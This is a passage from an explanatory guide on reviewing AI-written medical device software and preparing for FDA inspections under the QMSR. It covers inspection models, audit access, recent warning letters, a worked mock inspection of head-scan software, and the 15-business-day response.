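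Translating requirements into formal logic can also introduce errors. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test with 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. Software translated the requirements into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again. The two logic versions of nine requirements did not match at first, though the researchers' method repaired them all. A match doesn't prove that the first translation was right, so someone who understands the pump has to check it.

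### Matching review effort to possible harm

A firm that can't read all its code carefully should decide which parts to read first. Suppose the monitor's team receives 10,000 changed lines in a month and can carefully read 3,000. If it spreads its effort evenly, it reads only 30% of the changes to the alarm. If 1,500 of the changed lines affect the alarm or sensors, the team can read all of those and about 18% of the rest.

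Automated tests, static analysis and a quick human review may be enough for code that sets the colors on a settings screen. A settings screen that lets nurses mute the alarm needs much more attention. Code that exports patient reports falls in between. A formatting mistake may be harmless, but sending a report to the wrong patient's file could affect treatment, so someone other than the code's author should write the tests for patient identity.

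For the alarm and sensor code, an engineer should read every changed line and a clinician should examine decisions such as how long to reuse a reading. The team should add independent tests and fault injection, and consider proving small, stable parts correct, such as the rule that triggers the alarm. If the AI produces more alarm code than people can review this way, the firm should slow code generation or delay the release.

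This approach works only if the parts are separate enough that a fault in a low-risk part can't disable a high-risk one. The team has to test that separation too, for example by crashing the report exporter and checking that the alarm still sounds.

### The missing evidence on medical software

None of the medical studies here measures how often serious faults in AI-written device code reach patients. In Wang, Beaudry and colleagues (2026), *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, a physicist using AI took about 13 hours to build a program that tracks radioactive seeds for cancer treatment. A colleague with little coding experience later changed the equation for radioactive decay with one instruction, in under ten minutes. The team used no automated tests or outside code review, gave no defect count, and acknowledges that its checks fall short of what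 a medical device needs.

*AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026) is a debate between two medical physicists. Yi Wang argues that AI coding tools are already widely used and that no rise in safety incidents has appeared. Alon Witztum replies that vendors don't have to disclose their use of AI and that no surveillance system tags incidents by who or what wrote the code. Witztum's reply is persuasive because a rise in incidents could easily go unnoticed, though the lack of tracking isn't evidence that AI-written code has caused harm.

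A useful experiment would be to plant clinically serious faults in both human-written and AI-written device code, then measure how many of them reviewers find under a realistic workload. Manufacturers could also link complaints and field corrections to change records that identify AI-written code, and count serious faults per change. They would probably need to pool their results, because even if one firm released 300 AI-written alarm changes and careful follow-up found no serious faults, the true rate could be as high as about one in 100.

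## What FDA investigators examine and how to be ready

FDA reviewers see part of a manufacturer's evidence in its marketing submission. The rest, including the reasons for every decision not to file, stays in the firm's records until an investigator asks for it. Since February 2, 2026, investigators have followed FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), usually cited as Compliance Program 7382.850, which replaced the Quality System Inspection Technique. It instructs FDA staff on how to check whether a firm meets the rules that bind it, chiefly the QMSR. The program itself is neither a regulation nor guidance, and it does not bind manufacturers.

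### How an inspection unfolds

Before a visit, the investigator reads adverse event reports, reports of corrections and removals, and any complaints the FDA has received about the firm's devices. The FDA can also demand records before or instead of a visit under section 704(a)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Hogan Lovells' *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual for the QMSR age* advises firms to be able to assemble their core records quickly, since a slow response could lead to a more onerous inspection.

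When investigators arrive at a US site, they hand over Form FDA 482, the notice of inspection. The FDA (2026) said in a town hall on April 1 that they then usually tour the site, ask what the firm does there, interview staff, watch processes in action and read documents. At a software company with no factory, much of this probably happens in front of a screen.

The investigator chooses records based on the device's risks, not by statistical sampling. The investigator works out which failures could hurt a patient, reads the firm's risk management file to see how the firm controls them, and then checks whether those controls exist in practice. Suppose the maker of the head-scan software in the earlier examples has 500 complaints on file, three of them about missed bleeds. A random sample of ten would leave out all three about 94% of the time. An investigator who selects by risk would probably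 open those three first.

An investigator's authority over design records begins only once the firm has made the device or has taken a step such as filing a marketing submission. The FDA also instructs investigators to keep opinions about a design's safety or adequacy off the list of observations they leave with the firm. An investigator would therefore not write that a sensitivity of 90% is too low, but could write that the firm skipped a test its own procedure requires.

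The FDA counts recently cleared devices among those that deserve earlier inspection, so a start-up with a new AI-enabled device is unlikely to be among the last inspected. Makers of class I devices have the lowest priority. Firms in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit serves regulators in several countries, normally avoid routine FDA inspections but can still be inspected for a specific cause. Keisha Thomas, who oversees compliance and quality at the FDA's device center, said in June that rising complaints or recalls could bring investigators to these firms too (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*).

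### Six areas, four other requirements and two models

The FDA has sorted the QMSR's requirements into six quality-system areas:

- Change Control, which asks whether the firm assesses the risk and impact of changes before it makes them
- Design and Development
- Management Oversight
- Measurement, Analysis, and Improvement, which includes complaints, internal audits and corrective action
- Outsourcing and Purchasing
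- Production and Service Provision

Investigators also check any applicable FDA requirements for adverse event reporting, reports of corrections and removals, device tracking, and unique device identification. Tracking applies only to devices for which the FDA has issued a tracking order. Every inspection also covers the firm's registration, marketing authorizations, response to earlier observations, and anything specific to the assignment.

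Each of the six quality-system areas contains several elements, each tied to particular clauses of the regulation. Under Model 1, the investigator chooses at least one element from each area. The FDA uses this model for routine inspections of firms with an acceptable record, follow-up after regulatory action, inspections prompted by a specific problem or product risk, and checks after a PMA approval.

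Model 2 has a fixed minimum of 22 elements, plus one for sterile products. The FDA uses it for firms with no inspection history and before it approves a PMA. A young AI company should therefore prepare for Model 2 at its first routine inspection. The lists for both models are minimums, and FDA officials said at the town hall that investigators routinely go beyond them.

The elements most relevant to software and changes are these:

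| Element | Area | ISO 13485 clauses | In the Model 2 minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and Process Changes | Change Control | 7.3.9 and 7.3.10, plus 4.1.4, 7.2.2, 7.5.6 and 7.5.7 | Yes |
| Software Changes | Change Control | 4.1.6, 7.5.6, 7.6 | No |
| Purchasing Changes | Change Control | 7.4.2, 7.4.3 | No |
| QMS Changes | Change Control | 4.1.4 and 5.4.2, plus the clauses on documents, records, management review and improvement | No |
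| Design and Development Software Validation | Design and Development | 7.3.7 | Yes |
| Control of Design and Development Changes | Design and Development | 7.3.9 | Not by name |
| QMS Software Validation | Management Oversight | 4.1.6 | No |

The "Software Changes" element covers software that the firm uses to run its quality system, make its products or take measurements. This includes an update to the tool that stores test results, and might include an update to an AI coding assistant. A retrained AI model inside the device instead falls under Product and Process Changes, which includes clause 7.3.9 on design changes. A firm that prepares only for Software Changes would have the wrong records ready for a retrained model.

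Investigators may also review whether a connected device meets section 524B(b)(2) of the Act, which requires keeping the device secure and supplying patches. The FDA can consider action if a device submitted after March 29, 2023 fails to meet this requirement.

Investigators are most likely to find an unreviewed software change when they check marketing authorization. They look for evidence that the firm assessed how each change affected the device's authorization, and they read the firm's website and social media for claims beyond the cleared use. An investigator who suspects that a change needed a new submission collects the evidence, but can list the problem as an observation only if the device center agrees. For a PMA device, if the center hasn't agreed before the inspection ends, the investigator raises the issue orally and sends the evidence to the center. A firm that receives no written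 observation about its changes therefore can't conclude that the FDA accepts all its decisions not to file.

The FDA can inspect component makers but seldom does outside PMA reviews, and it lists any problems it finds there against the device manufacturer. An investigator would probably treat the supplier of a foundation model the same way, so the manufacturer's supplier file may be all that the FDA sees of that relationship.

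### Access to audits and management reviews

The old Quality System Regulation exempted internal audit reports, supplier audit reports and management reviews from FDA inspection. ISO 13485 has no such exemption, and the law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the FDA decided not to carry the old one over into the QMSR. Investigators can now read all three kinds of record, including those written before February 2026. Firms don't have to rewrite older records in the new regulation's terms.

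Critics worry that auditors will write less frankly if a regulator may read their reports. The FDA used to share this concern. In a compliance policy guide, the FDA (2007) said it would not review or copy internal audit reports during routine inspections, because it wanted audits to be "candid and meaningful". It made exceptions for litigation, warrants and some investigations of clinical trials, and it could ask a firm to certify in writing that the audits had taken place.

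The FDA still listed that guide as current on its website the day after the QMSR took effect. The agency has added a note pointing manufacturers to the new regulation but has left the old promise in the text. Relying on that promise would be unwise because the guide isn't binding and FDA officials have since described a different policy.

At the April town hall, Thomas said that the FDA expects to review these processes at a firm's first routine inspection and before approving a PMA. In other inspections, whether it reviews them depends on what the investigator finds. If design faults led to a major recall, for example, the investigator might ask how the firm had audited its design process. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Thomas told a legal conference in May that the FDA needs a reason to open the files, such as violations in risk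 management. The two accounts differ, but they are compatible if the May remark was about inspections under Model 1. A firm awaiting its first inspection should assume that the investigator will review these processes.

There is little evidence so far on how the change affects candor in internal audits. On the same conference panel, the lawyer Philip Desjardins said that clients had not yet raised the issue but that it was too early to tell. Jaimi Gaffe, a lawyer at Johnson & Johnson, said the company had trained its staff on the change and was being "more careful" about the language in internal audits. Nobody has measured whether more careful language makes the reports more accurate or just blander.

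The argument for giving FDA access to audit reports is that they can show whether a firm knew about a fault and did not correct it. Vague reports also protect a firm less than they seem to. If an investigator finds a problem within an hour that last year's audit missed, the audit process looks inadequate. The best entry is factual and leads to a correction: "Four of the 20 change records examined had no approval dated before release (clause 7.3.9); see corrective action 31." This is more useful to the firm than "opportunities exist to strengthen change control", and easier to defend than "change control is a disaster".

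An outside audit can't replace a firm's internal audit. The FDA accepts that an ISO 13485 certification audit can supplement the firm's internal audit program, but the QMSR has requirements beyond the standard, and outside auditors normally don't follow the firm's own audit procedure.

### The first observations under the new rule

By early May, the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the QMSR. Between February and mid-April, observations most often concerned risk management, followed by outsourcing and purchasing, then complaint handling. Problems with unique device identifiers and corrective actions were also among the most common. In June, Thomas gave an updated ranking: risk management, corrective action, the risk-based approach to the quality system, complaint handling and purchasing. *The QMSR is Here* (Mullen and Petrikovsky, 2026) reports that risk management accounted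 for more than 20% of all citations by August, combining citations for missing processes with those for missing records.

These figures don't show that firms have become worse at managing risk. FDA compliance officer Jeffrey Wooley said the agency used to cite risk failures under design validation, according to RAPS's *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR*. The QMSR makes the requirement explicit in its own clause, so the same failure now counts under a different heading. Thomas also said it was early to identify trends, and that investigators were making the same citations as before in a different order. The rankings cover all kinds of device makers, so they can't show how software firms compare.

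The officials' descriptions of the failures are more useful than the rankings. Thomas said many firms have a risk management file and a procedure but don't apply them across the whole quality system. Laureen Geniusz, another FDA official, said some firms produce procedures that aren't specific to the process. An AI company could easily make this mistake by buying template procedures written for hardware. The templates might explain how to inspect a delivery of steel but not how to check a delivery of labeled scans.

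### Warning letters

A warning letter is the FDA's main way of telling a firm that it has found significant violations and expects prompt correction. The agency published the first two under the QMSR in August 2026.

The July 21 letter to Koven Technologies is the more relevant to change control. The FDA cited the firm under clause 7.3.9 for having no documented procedures to control design changes and to judge their significance for function, performance, usability, safety and regulatory requirements. It also cited clause 7.1 because the risk files left out potential risks. Mullen and Petrikovsky expect the FDA to challenge the content of risk files more often. Such challenges are consistent with the instruction to keep opinions about a design off the list of observations, because an omitted risk is a gap in a required record.

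The letter to Linemaster Switch Corporation, dated May 27, listed five violations. One, under clause 7.1, was a risk management procedure that did not define who does the work, how they document it or when they must update it. The procedure also didn't explain how complaints, adverse events and recalls feed into the risk file. Mullen and Petrikovsky don't identify either company's products as software, but both clauses also apply to software makers. The head-scan software's manufacturer would have Linemaster's problem if its support desk never passed radiologists' complaints to the risk team.

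RAPS's *FDA warns firms for marketing unauthorized devices, shoddy complaint handling* reports that the FDA recently warned a distributor and device maker for selling sleep apnea machines and related software without the proper authorization, and for inadequate complaint handling. The letter to Purolea, described earlier, concerned records written by AI agents, but Purolea makes drugs and the FDA applied drug regulations. A device investigator could also reasonably ask which employee checked an AI-written procedure or complaint summary.

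The FDA inspected IsoTis OrthoBiologics, Longhorn Vaccines and Diagnostics, and Medline Industries before February 2 but sent their warning letters afterward. It alleged violations of the old regulation and told the firms that their corrections must meet the new one.

### A mock inspection

FDA has never inspected the head-scan software's manufacturer, so the investigator uses Model 2. The most notable adverse event report describes a small bleed that the software failed to flag on August 11. The radiologist also overlooked it, and the patient needed emergency surgery the next day. The firm has an authorized PCCP that allows retraining. Suppose the plan also requires two radiologists to label every training scan.

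The investigator follows the complaint through six records:

| Record | Question asked | What answers it | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | What happened, and how did you decide whether to report it? | Complaint file with the device identifier, the investigation and the reporting decision | The firm closed the complaint without an investigation or a written reason for skipping one |
| Model version | Which version analyzed this scan? | Device log and release record | The file names the product but not the version the hospital was running that day |
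| Retraining | What changed from the previous version, and how did you test it? | Change record that identifies the planned change, the training and test sets, and the results | The test report names a folder whose contents have since changed |
| Approval | Who approved the release, and why did it need no new 510(k)? | Approval dated before release, with a check of each step in the plan | Someone ticked "covered by PCCP" without checking the steps |
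| Supplier | Who labeled the scans, and how do you control their work? | Supplier evaluation, written agreement, and an assessment of each change the supplier announced | A notice of a change is sitting in an engineer's inbox |
| Corrective action | What did you do to prevent a repeat, and did it work? | Cause, scope, action taken and evidence that it was effective | The firm examined one case and never looked for others |

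The first three records are sound. The complaint file is complete, and the firm reported the event on time. The device log shows that version 2.4 scored the scan 0.44, just below the alert threshold of 0.50. The change record links version 2.4 to the planned change, names the training set and shows that the model passed its test by flagging 376 of the 400 bleeds in the test set.

The approval also looks sound at first. The quality manager signed it on June 12, three days before release, and wrote that the team had followed every step of the plan.

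The supplier file contradicts that statement. On March 30 the contractor that labels the scans emailed the firm to say that, from April 1, one radiologist would read each scan instead of two. An engineer filed the email, but nobody assessed the change. As a result, 6,000 of the 20,000 scans used to train version 2.4 had only one reader. The firm therefore didn't follow its plan, and may have been selling version 2.4 without the clearance it needed.

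The firm had closed the complaint with the note "Sensitivity is 94%, so some misses are expected." The note is true, but the investigator searches the complaint database and finds three more missed small bleeds from three other hospitals, all since June, after none in the previous year. Nobody at the firm had connected the four cases, and the risk file still contains the estimate made before release.

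The investigator now has evidence for several observations. The firm did not assess a change in a purchased service (clause 7.4.3), released a design change without an adequate review (7.3.9), and did not use complaints to update its view of the risk (7.1 and 8.2.1). The question of the missing 510(k) goes to the device center. The investigator doesn't have to prove that the single-reader labels caused the missed bleeds, and wouldn't write that the model misses too many bleeds.

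The firm could have avoided most of this in April. If someone had logged the contractor's notice, a second radiologist could have read the 6,000 scans before training began. At two minutes a scan, that would have taken 200 hours.

A firm can rehearse by taking its most serious complaint and asking someone from another team to follow it through the same six questions. Tonya Wilbon of the FDA suggested a similar exercise at the town hall, which was to start with a risk to patients and trace its controls through every process that involves them. The firm should also time the search for each record and check that old versions of the model still run. If the complaint leads to a bug fix that an AI model wrote, the code change and the name of its reviewer take the place of the retraining record. When the rehearsal reveals a missing record, the firm should write a new one that explains the gap and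 is dated the day it is written, because filling in the old form after the fact would create a false record.

### Outcomes and the 15-business-day response

If the investigator finds significant problems, the firm receives a list of observations on Form FDA 483, with the most serious first. The investigator discusses lesser matters with management and describes them in the inspection report. The firm can have short annotations added to the form, such as a promise to correct an observation. According to the form, the list is not exhaustive, so a firm that fixes only what is on it may leave other violations in place.

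The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes:

- No Action Indicated (NAI): the investigator found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action.
- Voluntary Action Indicated (VAI): the investigator found problems, but they fall below the threshold for regulatory action.
- Official Action Indicated (OAI): the problems are serious enough for FDA staff to recommend regulatory action.

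The mock inspection would probably start with a proposed classification of Official Action Indicated (OAI). The FDA instructs its inspection staff to propose OAI when a change appears to need a new clearance and the firm has made no submission. Other grounds include having no risk management process, failing to assess design changes before making them, and repeating a significant fault from an earlier inspection. The device center then reviews the evidence, including the firm's response, and can choose a different classification.

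The firm should respond in writing within 15 business days after the inspection closes. If the inspection closes on Friday, November 20, 2026, the response is due by Monday, December 14, because Thanksgiving doesn't count. The compliance program doesn't bind the firm to this date, but missing the date is risky. Before starting regulatory action, the FDA considers a firm's voluntary efforts if the agency learns of them in time.

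Few firms can fix everything in three weeks, so a good response separates finished work from planned work and gives a date for each remaining step. The head-scan software's manufacturer might report that it has returned hospitals to version 2.3, warned them about small bleeds, and decided whether it has to report the correction under Part 806. It could then commit to search two years of correspondence for other supplier notices, change the approval form so that someone confirms each step of the plan, and have a second radiologist label the 6,000 scans. To test the correction, it could check after three months that every new supplier notice has an assessment.

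FDA staff look at how deeply the firm investigated the cause, whether it searched the rest of the quality system, what it did about products already in use, and how it will prove that the correction works. A response that says only "We have retrained the engineer" would be weak.

Even a good response doesn't rule out regulatory action. The FDA can send a warning letter, or an untitled letter for less serious violations, and can call the firm's managers to a meeting. It can also detain devices, order a recall, seek civil penalties, or ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. After a warning letter, investigators check at the next inspection whether the corrections worked. If a firm repeatedly fixes its problems and then lets them return, the FDA may ask for yearly certification by an outside expert for up to two years. The chief executive then has to certify that they have personally read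 the expert's report and that the firm has made the corrections in it.
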